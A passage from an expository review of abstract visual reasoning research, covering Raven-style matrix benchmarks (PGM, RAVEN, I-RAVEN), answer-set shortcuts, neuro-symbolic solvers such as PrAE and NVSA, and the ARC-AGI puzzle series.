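Extrapolation had the largest drop, 52.1 points, although its puzzles use the same triples as interpolation. Barrett and colleagues suspect that the network could not properly perceive shades and sizes outside its training range. If so, it may have learned the rules but had no usable values to apply them to, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish that from a failure to learn the rules.

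### Does a rule label explain the answer?

Barrett and colleagues also trained WReN to name the parts of the rule. They gave each puzzle twelve yes-or-no labels, two for the objects, five for the attributes and five for the relations. The network predicted these labels as well as the answer, and training reduced the combined error

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{answer}} + \beta L_{\text{labels}},$$

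where $\beta$ sets how much the labels count. With $\beta = 10$, accuracy on neutral puzzles rose from 62.6% to 76.9%. It also rose from 41.9% to 56.3% on held-out triple pairs, and from 27.2% to 51.7% on held-out attribute pairs. The labels helped the network to combine rules it had already practised, but did little when a rule itself was new or when shades and sizes lay outside the training range. Held-out triples went from 19.0% to 20.1%. Extrapolation fell from 17.2% to 15.5%, although its validation accuracy jumped from 69.3% to 93.6%.

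The paper calls these labels symbolic explanations, but they are less than a statement of the rule. Consider two puzzles with two triples each:

- Puzzle 1: (progression, shape, colour) and (XOR, shape, size)
- Puzzle 2: (XOR, shape, colour) and (progression, shape, size)

Two matrix puzzles with different rules can both get the labels shape, colour, size, progression and XOR, because the labels list the attributes and relations but not which relation applies to which attribute. A network could therefore predict all twelve labels correctly and still match the relations to the wrong attributes.

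This loss of information seems to lower accuracy. Several groups found that training on labels of this kind made networks less accurate on RAVEN, whose puzzles each have many more rules. Małkiński and Mańdziuk report in their survey that they removed the problem by giving every combination of rule and attribute its own label.

When WReN predicted the labels correctly, it chose the right answer 87.4% of the time, compared with 34.8% when it got them wrong. The relation mattered most. Accuracy was 86.8% when the network predicted the relation correctly and 32.1% when it did not. Barrett and colleagues conclude that identifying the relation is the most critical part of the task.

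These figures show that correct labels and correct answers tend to occur together. The network may work out the relation and use it to choose, but a puzzle with small differences in size could also cause both a wrong label and a wrong answer, even if neither depended on the other. If the figures come from the neutral test, where overall accuracy was 76.9%, the labels were right for about 80% of the puzzles, and about one in eleven of the network's right answers came with wrong labels. The predicted labels do not explain the choice in at least those cases.

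The usual design of such networks also makes the rule labels a poor guide to how the networks reach their answers. *One Self-Configurable Model to Solve Many Abstract Visual Reasoning Problems* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2023) describes a network in which one internal representation feeds separate outputs for the answer and the rule. The answer output never receives the predicted rule, so deleting the rule output after training would not change any answer.

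The rule output is therefore much like a probe trained together with the network, and it has the same limits. Training on labels can shape the shared representation in ways that help the network answer, which would explain the gains in accuracy. But showing that the network uses the rule on a particular puzzle would require an intervention such as activation patching.

### How the wrong answers gave RAVEN away

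RAVEN (2019) has matrices in seven layouts, such as a single central shape, a three-by-three grid of shapes, or one shape inside another. Its four rules are constant, progression, arithmetic (the third value is the sum or difference of the first two) and "distribute three", which is the same as PGM's consistent union. Its puzzles average 6.29 rules, compared with 1.37 in PGM. People scored 84.4% on RAVEN, and some networks soon scored higher.

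In RAVEN, the right answer tended to be the candidate with the most common attributes. I-RAVEN keeps RAVEN's grids and rules but builds the answer sets with a different procedure, which *Learning to reason over visual objects* (2023) calls an attribute bisection tree. The opening puzzle, whose answer was four black squares, can illustrate the difference with eight candidates.

In the biased set below, each wrong candidate changes one attribute of the right answer. The balanced set starts with the right answer and doubles in three steps, adding a copy with three shapes instead of four, then grey copies of both, then copies of all four with triangles instead of squares. For each candidate, the "matches" columns give the sum of three counts: how many of the eight candidates have the same number of shapes, how many have the same shade, and how many have the same shape. Each count includes the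 candidate itself.

| Biased set | Matches | Balanced set | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4 black squares** | **6 + 6 + 5 = 17** | **4 black squares** | **4 + 4 + 4 = 12** |
| 3 black squares | 1 + 6 + 5 = 12 | 3 black squares | 12 |
| 5 black squares | 1 + 6 + 5 = 12 | 4 grey squares | 12 |
| 4 grey squares | 6 + 1 + 5 = 12 | 3 grey squares | 12 |
| 4 white squares | 6 + 1 + 5 = 12 | 4 black triangles | 12 |
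| 4 black triangles | 6 + 6 + 1 = 13 | 3 black triangles | 12 |
| 4 black circles | 6 + 6 + 1 = 13 | 4 grey triangles | 12 |
| 4 black pentagons | 6 + 6 + 1 = 13 | 3 grey triangles | 12 |

In the biased set, a solver can find the answer by choosing the candidate with the highest total. In the balanced set, all eight candidates have the same total, and any of them could have been the starting point, so the solver has to look at the grid.

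The repair had a large effect on some networks. CoPINet, which has a component that contrasts the candidates with one another, scored 91.4% on RAVEN and 46.1% on I-RAVEN. A version that received only the answer pictures scored 94.2% on RAVEN, better than both the complete network and people, but only 14.2% on I-RAVEN.

The Scattering Compositional Learner (SCL) splits its internal lists of numbers into groups and applies the same small network to each. Given the whole puzzle, it scored 91.6% on RAVEN and 95.0% on I-RAVEN. Given only the candidate answers, it scored 94.2% on RAVEN and 12.2% on I-RAVEN. The same design could therefore learn either to count common attributes or to relate the candidates to the grid, depending on which worked on the puzzles. The 95.0% on I-RAVEN is hard to explain without some use of the grid, but the 91.6% on RAVEN could have come from either method.

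Small flaws in answer sets are hard to avoid. On RAVEN-FAIR, another attempt to repair RAVEN's answer sets, a network that saw only the answer choices still scored 17.2%, which is why Małkiński and Mańdziuk recommend I-RAVEN in their survey.

### Familiar rules on a new attribute

Removing the shortcut makes a high score more meaningful, but I-RAVEN still draws its training and test puzzles from the same source. PGM has regimes that test wider generalisation, but their size discouraged people from using them. Of the 32 methods in the 2022 survey, only nine had results for all eight regimes, and those nine were variants of four networks. *Learning to reason over visual objects* used only three regimes because of their size.

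To reduce the resources such tests need, *A-I-RAVEN and I-RAVEN-Mesh* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2024) introduces ten regimes based on I-RAVEN, each with 42,000 training puzzles. In the four main regimes, one attribute stays constant along every row during training and follows some other rule in the test. For example, when the held-out attribute is type, each training row contains one kind of shape. The network learns the progression, arithmetic and distribute-three rules only on other attributes, such as size and colour, and has to apply them to the type of shape in the test. Three more regimes hold out two attributes at once, and in the last three, colour follows a single rule other than constant during training.

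The researchers trained 13 networks on each regime, all with rule labels in the improved form. These are the best test results for the regimes that keep attributes constant in training, each with the same network's validation score, in percent.

| Held-out attribute | Best network | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and number | DRNet | 97.8 | 77.5 |
| Colour | DRNet | 95.4 | 70.0 |
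| Size | SCL | 94.0 | 65.6 |
| Type | SCL | 95.9 | 49.5 |
| Colour and size | SCL | 94.2 | 40.8 |
| Size and type | SCL | 97.2 | 33.5 |
| Colour and type | SCL | 96.4 | 32.0 |

The 12.5% expected from guessing is too low a baseline for these scores, all of which are well above it. In the balanced answer set above, a solver who found the rules for number and shade but ignored shape would have two candidates left and be right half the time. A solver who ignored two attributes would have four left and be right a quarter of the time. If the answer sets in A-I-RAVEN resemble that example, the scores of 49.5% for type and 32.0% for colour and type might reflect little more than knowledge of the rules for the other attributes.

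The 77.5% average for position and number also overstates how well DRNet transfers those rules. In four of the seven layouts, each part of the picture holds one object in a fixed place, so there is no position or number rule to transfer, and DRNet scored at least 97% on all of them. It scored 41.8%, 41.3% and 65.4% on the three layouts where position and number can vary.

Some networks seem to have learned the restriction in their training puzzles. When type (shape) was the held-out attribute, MRNet scored 93.0% in validation but 19.4% in the test, far below what it could have scored by ignoring type. It had probably learned to reject candidates that changed the shape within a row, because shape stayed the same along rows in every training puzzle. PrAE, a neuro-symbolic system that combines a perception network with explicit rules, had a much smaller drop in one of the colour regimes, from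 65.1% to 62.3%.

Networks can do better if they train on some of the new material. I-RAVEN-Mesh, from the same paper, overlays a pattern of up to twelve lines on each picture and adds a rule for the lines. When trained on only about 650 of these puzzles, DRNet scored 50.6 points higher if it had first trained on I-RAVEN than if it started from scratch, but five of the nine networks compared gained less than 15 points. Earlier training can evidently make a new rule easier to learn without enabling the network to apply a known rule to a new attribute straight away.

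### Later results on the 2018 puzzles

By the 2022 survey, networks had improved greatly on PGM, but mostly in the regimes where WReN had already shown some ability. The table compares the percentage scores of WReN without labels with the best scores that Małkiński and Mańdziuk found for each regime.

| Regime | WReN, 2018 | Best by 2022 | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 62.6 | 98.0 | MLRN |
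| Interpolation | 64.4 | 84.6 | MXGNet |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 27.2 | 79.6 | SCL |
| Held-out triple pairs | 41.9 | 76.6 | SCL |
| Held-out triples | 19.0 | 30.8 | SCL |
| Held-out line type | 14.4 | 30.1 | MRNet |
| Held-out shape colour | 12.5 | 16.9 | MRNet |
| Extrapolation | 17.2 | 24.9 | NCD |

SCL and MXGNet achieved all their best scores when trained with rule labels, which again helped most with new combinations of familiar rules. MXGNet, from *Abstract Diagrammatic Reasoning with Multiplex Graph Networks* (2020), had the highest average, 47.3%, among methods with scores for all regimes.

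Accuracy in the neutral regime predicted accuracy in the other regimes poorly. MLRN, an extension of WReN, answered almost every neutral puzzle correctly but scored 57.8% on interpolation and 14.9% on extrapolation, both lower than WReN's scores in 2018. No network was best in every regime, and Małkiński and Mańdziuk suggest that each network's strengths were more a side effect of its design than something its designers had intended.

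NCD had the best extrapolation score, 24.9%, though it scored only 47.6% on neutral puzzles. It never received the right answers during training. It learned to tell the two complete rows of a grid from versions of the third row filled in with each candidate, then picked the candidate whose row looked most like a complete one. Its extrapolation score is low, but it suggests that some of what the other networks learned from millions of correct answers was no use outside the training range.

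### Solving a puzzle without earlier training

Barak and Loewenstein (2024), in *Untrained neural networks can demonstrate memorization-independent abstract reasoning*, went further and used networks with no earlier training. Their puzzles, which are simpler than Raven's matrices, each have a sequence of five pictures and four candidates for the sixth. One feature (the colour, number or size of the shapes) increases steadily through the sequence, while the others stay constant or vary at random.

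For every puzzle, the researchers took a new network with random stored values. The network never received the right answer, but it did adjust its values on the five pictures, so "untrained" means that it brought nothing from other puzzles. An encoder $Z$, made of three convolutional layers and five ordinary ones, turns each picture $x_i$ into a single number. The network then reduces the error

$$L = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\bigl(Z(x_i) - Z(x_{i+1}) + \theta\bigr)^2,$$

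where $\theta$ is an adjustable constant. The error is small when $Z$ changes by the same amount from each picture to the next. Suppose the encoder gives the five pictures the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and $\theta$ is 1. Each term is then zero. A candidate with the value 6 would continue the sequence with no error, whereas a candidate with the value 4 would give $(5 - 4 + 1)^2 = 4$. After just ten rounds of adjustment, the network picks the candidate with the smallest error.

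The networks averaged 58% accuracy across 24,000 puzzles with different features and numbers of distractors, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy was 70% for colour, 53% for size and 50% for number. Because each network was new, memory of similar puzzles cannot explain these results, though it might explain those of a network trained on a million matrices.

Barak and Loewenstein also worked out how the networks did it. Some units in the random convolutional layers happen to respond more and more strongly, or weakly, as the sequence goes on. The adjustments strengthen these units' influence on the encoder's output. When the researchers kept the convolutional layers fixed at their random values, accuracy hardly changed, at 57%. When they fixed the whole encoder, accuracy fell to 30%.

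The method's error formula rewards steady change, which builds in a strong assumption about the rule. The method also worked when the size of the shapes grew exponentially or like a square root, since the encoder can rescale any steady increase. But when a feature alternated between two values, accuracy was 24%, no better than guessing. The puzzles also didn't require a network to get the size of the step right. Colour and size had only six possible values each, so a sequence that rises at every step must end on the highest one, and a network could succeed by picking the most extreme candidate.

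Networks that kept their adjusted values through 1,000 easy puzzles became better at noticing changes in the feature they had practised, such as number, but worse at noticing changes in other features. They reached an average of 74% on the practised feature.

Barak and Loewenstein's study gives the clearest evidence in this group that a network can find a regularity without prior training on similar puzzles, but the regularity is a single trend in one sequence. A matrix like the one solved by hand requires separate conclusions about number, shape and shade, and then a choice that satisfies all of them. Barak and Loewenstein acknowledge that their model cannot break a problem into parts like this, has no working memory to hold intermediate results, and cannot explain its choices.

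## What changes when the rules are built into the system?

Neuro-symbolic systems have the separate steps and working memory that Barak and Loewenstein's networks lacked, because their designers build both in. A neural network turns each picture into named values such as "four" or "black", and an explicit reasoner applies rules to those values. Every intermediate result has a name, so people can compare it with the puzzle.

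### One puzzle, step by step

*Abstract Spatial-Temporal Reasoning via Probabilistic Abduction and Execution* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) presents a solver of this kind called PrAE. It infers the rule that best explains the pictures (abduction), then applies that rule to predict the missing picture (execution).

The rows of the puzzle solved by hand earlier hold 1, 2 and 3 white shapes, then 4, 1 and 5 grey shapes, then 2 and 2 black shapes and the empty cell. On this puzzle, PrAE slides a window over each picture, and a small convolutional network estimates whether each region contains an object and, if so, its shape, size and shade. A fixed calculation combines these estimates into probabilities for the whole picture. To find the probability of four objects, for example, it computes the chance that exactly four given regions are occupied, then adds up these chances for every possible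 set of four regions.

Suppose the network is certain about everything except four of the numbers.

| Cell | Likelier number | Other possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Row 2, first | 4 (probability 0.9) | 3 (0.1) |
| Row 2, third | 5 (0.8) | 4 (0.2) |
| Row 3, first | 2 (0.9) | 3 (0.1) |
| Row 3, second | 2 (0.8) | 3 (0.2) |

The reasoner then scores every rule $r$ on its list, separately for each attribute:

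$$P(r) \propto \sum_{S \in \text{valid}(r)} \ \prod_{i=1}^{8} P(s_i = S_i).$$

Here $s_i$ is the attribute's value in picture $i$, $S$ is one possible set of values for the eight given pictures, and $\text{valid}(r)$ contains every set that obeys the rule. Two readings of row 2 obey the sum rule. The reading 4, 1, 5 has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and 3, 1, 4 has probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Row 1 obeys the rule for certain, and row 3 can't break it because its third number is missing, so the sum rule scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. "Goes up by one" fits row 1 but no reading of row 2, so it scores zero, as do the other rules.

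PrAE applies the most likely rule to row 3. The missing number is 4 with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. It is 5 with probability 0.26, the total for 2 + 3 and 3 + 2, and 6 with probability 0.02. PrAE applies the rules for shade and shape in the same way and predicts black squares.

Finally, PrAE compares this prediction with each candidate using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Measured in bits, the divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no values in common.

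| Candidate | Number | Shade | Shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: three black squares | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B: four grey squares | 0.16 | 1 | 0 | 1.16 |
| **C: four black squares** | **0.16** | **0** | **0** | **0.16** |
| D: four black triangles | 0.16 | 0 | 1 | 1.16 |

The prediction comes from the grid alone, so a solver like this can't choose an answer by counting common attributes among the candidates.

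### Adding numbers by combining vectors

PrAE has to add up every combination of values that obeys a rule, which is slow when an attribute has many possible values. *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues, 2022) introduced NVSA, a system that replaces this search with arithmetic on long vectors.

NVSA's reasoner represents each value as a list of 1,024 numbers, divided into four blocks of 256. Each block is all zeros except for a single one. An operation called *binding*, written $\odot$, combines two such vectors by adding the positions of their ones, block by block, and wrapping round at the end of the block. To represent quantities, the designers pick a random base vector $e$ and let the number $v$ be $e$ bound together $v$ times, written $e^v$. It follows that

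$$e^a \odot e^b = e^{a+b},$$

so binding two vectors adds the numbers they stand for.

A small version with two blocks of seven positions is enough to check the row 2, 3, 5. The positions in each block are numbered from 0 to 6, and the base vector has its ones at positions 3 and 5.

| Number | Position in block 1 | Position in block 2 | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 5 = 10, wraps to 3 | 0000001 0001000 |
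| 3 | 3 × 3 = 9, wraps to 2 | 3 × 5 = 15, wraps to 1 | 0010000 0100000 |
| 5 | 5 × 3 = 15, wraps to 1 | 5 × 5 = 25, wraps to 4 | 0100000 0000100 |

Binding the vectors for 2 and 3 gives position 6 + 2 = 8 in the first block, which wraps to 1, and position 3 + 1 = 4 in the second. This is the vector for 5, so the row obeys the sum rule. The similarity between two vectors is the share of blocks that match, which is 1 here. If the third number were 6, its ones would be at positions 4 and 2, so neither block would match and the similarity would be 0.

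The method also works when the network assigns probabilities to several values. A cell that holds 2 with probability 0.9 and 3 with probability 0.1 becomes the weighted sum $0.9e^2 + 0.1e^3$. Binding it with $e^3$ gives $0.9e^5 + 0.1e^6$, whose similarity to $e^5$ is 0.9. PrAE would get the same number by listing the cases, while NVSA handles them all in one operation. Chance overlaps between vectors add some noise, so NVSA treats any similarity below 0.05 as zero.

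For a rule such as "one of each shape per row", NVSA gives each shape its own random vector with no numerical meaning. The order of binding doesn't matter, so circle $\odot$ square $\odot$ triangle is the same for every row that follows the rule. NVSA checks whether the first two rows give matching results, and whether the first two columns do. It then unbinds triangle and circle, the two shapes already in row 3, from the row result, which leaves square.

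Binding also solves a problem in perception. A network with separate units for "red", "blue", "square" and "triangle" would respond identically to a red square beside a blue triangle and a blue square beside a red triangle. NVSA binds the attributes of each object into a single vector, and its dictionary has a different vector for each of 6,600 combinations of shape, size, shade and position. An image-recognition network learns to output the sum of the vectors for the objects in a picture.

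### Accuracy and speed

NVSA averaged 87.7% on RAVEN and 88.1% on I-RAVEN. The scores are close, as expected from a system that can't use RAVEN's biased answer sets. Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues also retrained PrAE, which uses explicit rules too, but it averaged 60.3% on RAVEN and 71.1% on I-RAVEN, so explicit rules do not guarantee high accuracy.

The NVSA paper calls its results a record, but that depends on whether they are compared with retrained or published scores. SCL averaged 84.3% on I-RAVEN when retrained for the paper, far below the 95.0% reported for it elsewhere. On PGM's neutral regime, NVSA scored 68.3%, the same as the retrained MRNet network but well below MRNet's published 93.4%.

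The paper's claim that NVSA reasons two orders of magnitude faster than symbolic search also needs qualifying. The table shows how many minutes three reasoners, given the true attributes, took to solve 2,000 RAVEN puzzles for the three layouts that contain a grid of shapes.

| Reasoner | 2×2 grid | 3×3 grid | Grid inside a shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrAE as published | 1.0 | 648.1 | 1.4 |
| PrAE with an unrestricted search | 1.1 | 15,408.5 | 2.2 |
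| NVSA | 12.6 | 63.2 | 18.5 |

On the 3×3 grid, NVSA was 244 times as fast as the unrestricted PrAE, the researchers' own modification, with almost the same accuracy (96.89% against 97.50%). It was only about ten times as fast as the published PrAE, which scored 94.21%. On the other two layouts, NVSA was slower than both versions.

In the 3×3 grid, however, shapes can occupy the nine places in 511 ways. An exhaustive search has to consider all of the more than 260 million ways that three such arrangements can form a one-of-each rule, while NVSA compares its result with only 511 vectors. NVSA's advantage therefore grows with the number of possible values, and its long vectors are a disadvantage on small puzzles.

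### Learning the rules instead of writing them

NVSA's designers wrote a formula for each rule by hand. Some of the same researchers later acknowledged that this requires "complete knowledge of the problem". Hersche, di Stefano and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Abduction for Visual Abstract Reasoning via Learning Rules in Vector-symbolic Architectures*, introduced Learn-VRF, which starts from one general form:

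$$\hat{a}_{33} = (c_1 \odot c_2 \odot c_3) \oslash (c_4 \odot c_5 \odot c_6).$$

The symbol $\oslash$ undoes binding, so for numbers the formula adds three values and subtracts three others. Each $c$ is a mixture of the known cells and a neutral vector that stands for zero, with weights adjusted in training. On a new puzzle, the system sets its confidence in a formula by checking how well versions of it predict the third cells of rows 1 and 2.

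After training the system, the researchers kept only the largest weight in each slot and cancelled terms that appeared on both sides. The formulas below are the five the system learned for puzzles with a single central shape, written as ordinary arithmetic, where $x_{12}$ is the value in row 1, column 2.

| Learned formula for the missing value | Rule |
|---|---|
| $x_{31} + x_{32}$ | Sum |
| $x_{31} - x_{32}$ | Difference |
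| $x_{13} + x_{31} - x_{11}$ | Progression |
| $x_{11} + x_{31} - x_{12}$ | Constant, or one of each in one order |
| $x_{32} + x_{12} - x_{11}$ | Constant, or one of each in the other order |

Two of these formulas each cover the constant rule and half of the one-of-each rule, so the formulas do not match the designers' list one for one. For progression, a person would probably find the third number in row 3 by adding the difference between the first two numbers to the second. Learn-VRF instead adds the total change across row 1 to the first number in row 3. The two methods agree if every row goes up by the same step, as in I-RAVEN. But if row 1 is 1, 2, 3 and row 3 starts 2, 4, the usual method gives 6 and the learned formula gives 4. One benefit of readable rules is that anyone can predict this mistake from the formula without running a test.

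The readable formula is still an approximation because it leaves out the smaller weights. Using one formula instead of blending several also makes the reasoning clearer but somewhat less accurate. Learn-VRF averaged 81.3% on I-RAVEN when it chose just one formula, and 84.1% when it blended the predictions of all five according to their confidence. Both versions received the true attributes, so these scores do not measure perception.

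Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Abductive Reasoning via Diverse Relation Representations in Vector-symbolic Architecture*, took a different approach with Rel-SAR. It describes every numerical rule by a few multipliers $p$ and a result $r$:

$$p_1x_1 + p_2x_2 + p_3x_3 = r.$$

A rule fits a puzzle if multiplying the cell values by the same multipliers and adding the products gives the same result in every row. The sum rule has multipliers −1, −1 and 1 and the result 0, so the row 2, 3, 5 gives −2 − 3 + 5 = 0. The one-of-each rule has three multipliers of 1 and allows any result that stays the same from row to row. The progression rule uses only pairs of neighbouring cells, with multipliers −1 and 1, and its result is the step between them. A second formula handles logical rules about which places are occupied. A neural network proposes the multipliers, and the system checks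 whether they give consistent results.

Working from pictures, Rel-SAR averaged 96.5% on RAVEN and 98.0% on I-RAVEN. DRNet, the best ordinary network in Sun and colleagues' comparison, did about the same, with 96.9% and 97.6%. ALANS, an earlier algebraic solver that represents values as matrices and learns the operations between them, averaged 78.5% on I-RAVEN.

Researchers have also tested all three vector systems on familiar rules applied to new attributes, as in PGM's held-out triples.

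| System | I-RAVEN accuracy | Accuracy on unseen pairs of rule and attribute | Layout for unseen pairs | Input for unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVSA | 88.1 | 77.8–100 | Two shapes side by side | Pictures |
| Learn-VRF | 84.1 | 98.8–100 | One central shape | True attributes |
| Rel-SAR | 98.0 | 70.7–100 | One central shape | True attributes |

Learn-VRF's scores on unseen pairs are higher than its average because they come from an easy layout, where it also scored 99.1% on familiar pairs. Its average is lower mostly because some layouts have rules about position, which its general form can't fully express. Still, it transfers rules very well because it uses the same five formulas for every attribute. A comparison system with a separate ordinary network for each attribute scored 97.6% on familiar pairs in the easy layout, but between 14.8% and 75.0% on unseen ones.

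Rel-SAR scored at least 97.9% on unseen rules for shape and size, but between 70.7% and 96.8% for shade. Sun and colleagues suspect that the network that proposes the multipliers causes the lower scores. Shade has ten values, while shape has five and size has six. If they are right, the neural part of the reasoner has the same weakness that PGM's extrapolation regime exposed.

When Rel-SAR trains from pictures, its training data include the correct multipliers for each puzzle, so "learning the rules" also overstates what it does. Sun and colleagues report that without such guidance, the system struggles to learn useful representations of the attributes.

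### Telling a misread shape from a wrong rule

Suppose a solver chooses D, four black triangles, in the puzzle above. It may have read the triangles in row 3 as squares and correctly concluded that the row still needed triangles. Or it may have read every shape correctly but decided that shape stays constant along a row. Both errors lead to the same answer but produce different intermediate results.

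| | Misread shape | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes read in row 3 | Square, circle | Triangle, circle |
| Rule chosen for shape | One of each per row | Constant |
| Prediction and answer | Triangle, D | Triangle, D |
| Answer after correcting the shapes | Square, C | Triangle, D |
| Answer after correcting the rule | Triangle, D | Square, C |

The interventions in the last two rows of the table are like activation patching, except that the experimenter knows in advance what the replaced values stand for. If the solver chooses the wrong rule because it misread a shape, correcting the shape also corrects the rule, which shows that the error began in perception.

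The same test works across thousands of puzzles. NVSA solved 57.1% of RAVEN's 3×3 grids from pictures, but its reasoner solved 96.89% when given the true attributes, so nearly all of its errors on this layout came from perception. When the researchers trained NVSA's perception network separately, with labels for every attribute, the complete system solved 96.3%.

Errors can come from the reasoner too. PrAE's reasoner made more mistakes on the three grid layouts than on the others even when given the true attributes, and Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues traced the problem to limits its designers had placed on its search. Removing those limits raised its accuracy on these layouts from 94–96% to 97–99%. They also found a fault in RAVEN itself. In 42% of the pictures with a grid inside a shape, squares of two different sizes looked identical because the resolution was too low. No solver could reliably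 tell these sizes apart, and a single accuracy score would not have shown the cause of the resulting errors.

### How much of the system is transparent?

PrAE and NVSA calculate their answers from the same values and rules that people can inspect. Given those values, the chosen rule faithfully explains the prediction. Probing a network cannot guarantee that its answers depend on what the probe finds.

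The values come from a neural network, and these systems don't show why it read a triangle as a square. When training includes no attribute labels, the names of the values may also be unreliable. If the network swapped circles and squares in every picture, the constant and one-of-each rules would still give the right answers, but the displayed shapes would be wrong.

Perception can also fail to generalise where the rules would succeed. Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues tested NVSA's perception network on pairs of attribute values that it had seen individually but never together, such as a familiar shape in a familiar place where that shape had never appeared. It scored 0% on all six kinds of pair, because each combination has its own unrelated vector and training had discouraged the network from producing the vectors for unseen combinations. An encoding that keeps attributes more separate raised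 the score to 72% for pairs of shape and shade but left it at 0% for two other kinds. Rel-SAR did better using similar vectors for neighbouring values, but its scores still ranged from 13.9% to 89.5%.

The other objection is that the designers supply too much. Zhang and colleagues took PrAE's rules from Carpenter and colleagues' catalogue and also fixed the attributes in advance. NVSA's reasoner is given each puzzle's layout, and its training data include the correct rule for each attribute. These systems choose a rule from a short list, which is much easier than inferring a rule that nobody has supplied.

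Defenders have a good answer to the objection about perception. Zhang and colleagues argue that separating perception from reasoning lets people analyse each part and replace one without rebuilding the other. A person can also check a reading such as "four black squares" against the picture without understanding the network that produced it. Because the reasoner works with probabilities, it can often recover from an uncertain reading, as in the example with the doubtful numbers.

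Their answer about supplied rules is weaker. PrAE doesn't use attribute labels, partly because people in the Amazon who were never schooled in such concepts can solve matrix puzzles. Hersche, di Stefano and colleagues say that Learn-VRF can work without being given the exact number of rules, since any extra formulas would duplicate others, but they set the number to match I-RAVEN in their experiments. Sun and colleagues point out that Rel-SAR's two general formulas replace a separate template for every rule.

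General formulas reduce the designers' work, but a solver still can't find a rule that its formulas can't express. The logical formula in Rel-SAR's experiments covers RAVEN's position rules but not PGM's XOR relation. Sun and colleagues give a longer formula that includes XOR, which they could write because they already knew the rule. If no one has listed a puzzle's rule in advance, the solver has to construct it, for example by searching through possible programs.

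## What does the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus test, and what kinds of system solve it?

PrAE and NVSA could work from a short list of rules because all of RAVEN's puzzles draw on the same few. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI, has its own rule, so nobody can give a solver the full list in advance. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first version in 2019. ARC Prize, a nonprofit he co-founded, now maintains the puzzles and runs competitions to solve them.

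### A small puzzle worked through

An ARC puzzle has a few pairs of grids and one more grid without its partner. Each pair shows a grid before and after some change. The solver has to work out the change and apply it to the last grid. In this made-up example, letters stand for coloured cells and dots for black ones.

```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
R . .     . . .      . . .     . . .      R . .     ? ? ?
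. . .  →  . . .      . B .  →  . . .      B . .  →  ? ? ?
. . .     R . .      . . .     . B .      . . G     ? ? ?
```

In Example 1, the red cell moves from the top of its column to the bottom. Turning the whole grid upside down would do that, but it would leave the blue cell of Example 2 in the middle row. "Move every coloured cell to the bottom row" fits both examples, but in the test grid the red and blue cells share a column and can't both occupy its bottom cell. A solver can avoid this conflict by treating the cells as blocks that fall until they land on something. The blue block lands on the floor, the red block lands on the blue one, and the green block is already at the bottom.

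```
. . .
R . .
B . G
```

Real puzzles usually have three to five example pairs, with grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey by Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026). The solver gets two attempts, and only an exact match counts. There are no candidate answers, so the solver can't infer the right one from the choices alone, as it could in RAVEN. Random guessing is also very unlikely to work, since ten colours can fill even a three-by-three grid in a billion ways.

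### What Chollet wanted to measure

People infer that blocks pile up from what they know about solid objects, since neither example shows it. Chollet designed the puzzles to need only "core knowledge priors" of this kind, which are basic abilities that developmental psychologists have identified. They include understanding that objects hold together and persist, that some things act towards goals, that things can be counted, and that shapes can be turned, mirrored or placed inside one another. The puzzles avoid language, school mathematics and cultural symbols, so that people and machines can start from the same knowledge.

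In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the 2019 paper that introduced the puzzles, Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can increase it by adding training data. Suppose two solvers with the same prior knowledge each get 80 puzzles out of 100 right, one after practising on a million similar puzzles and the other after ten. On Chollet's definition, the second is far more intelligent.

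A percentage score therefore covers only half of the definition. Keeping some puzzles private partly compensates for this, because nobody can memorise the answers to puzzles they haven't seen, but a developer can still practise on thousands of others in the same format.

### What the second and third versions changed

Vahdati and colleagues describe several weaknesses that successful solvers exposed in ARC-AGI-1. Most of its puzzles need only one or two steps, the same kinds of change recur, and a brute-force search with enough computing power can find many answers.

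ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but has longer chains of steps, shapes and colours used as symbols, and rules that apply differently depending on context. Its designers also chose puzzles with many plausible wrong answers. A harder version of the falling-blocks puzzle, for example, might remove any row that is full once the blocks have landed. The solver would then have to work out where the blocks land before it could tell which rows to remove. This dependence between steps makes ARC-AGI-2 a more direct test of stepwise reasoning than the matrices, where a solver can usually work out number, shape and shade in any order.

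ARC-AGI-2, the second version, is also hard for people. In a study of more than 400 people, the average participant scored 60%, and about three quarters of those who tried a given puzzle solved it. The frequently cited human score of 100% is for panels of people rather than individuals.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the pairs of grids with small video games. ARC Prize released a preview in July 2025 and the full set in March 2026. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what each action does and what counts as winning. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, lists four abilities that the games test: exploring, building a model that predicts what will happen, working out the goal, and planning. The player has to produce its own examples by trying things out, instead of getting examples picked by the puzzle's designer as in the earlier versions.

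The scoring also changed, so that a system scores less if it needs more actions than a human baseline. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. This scoring comes closer to Chollet's definition because it measures how much experience of a game the player needed.

### Finding the rule or predicting the grid

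A solver can look for a program $f$ that turns every example input into its output, and then run that program on the test grid:

$$f(x_1) = y_1,\quad f(x_2) = y_2, \qquad \hat{y} = f(x_{\text{test}}).$$

Or a network $g$ with stored values $\theta$ can take in all the grids at once and produce the answer directly:

$$\hat{y} = g_\theta(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, x_{\text{test}}).$$

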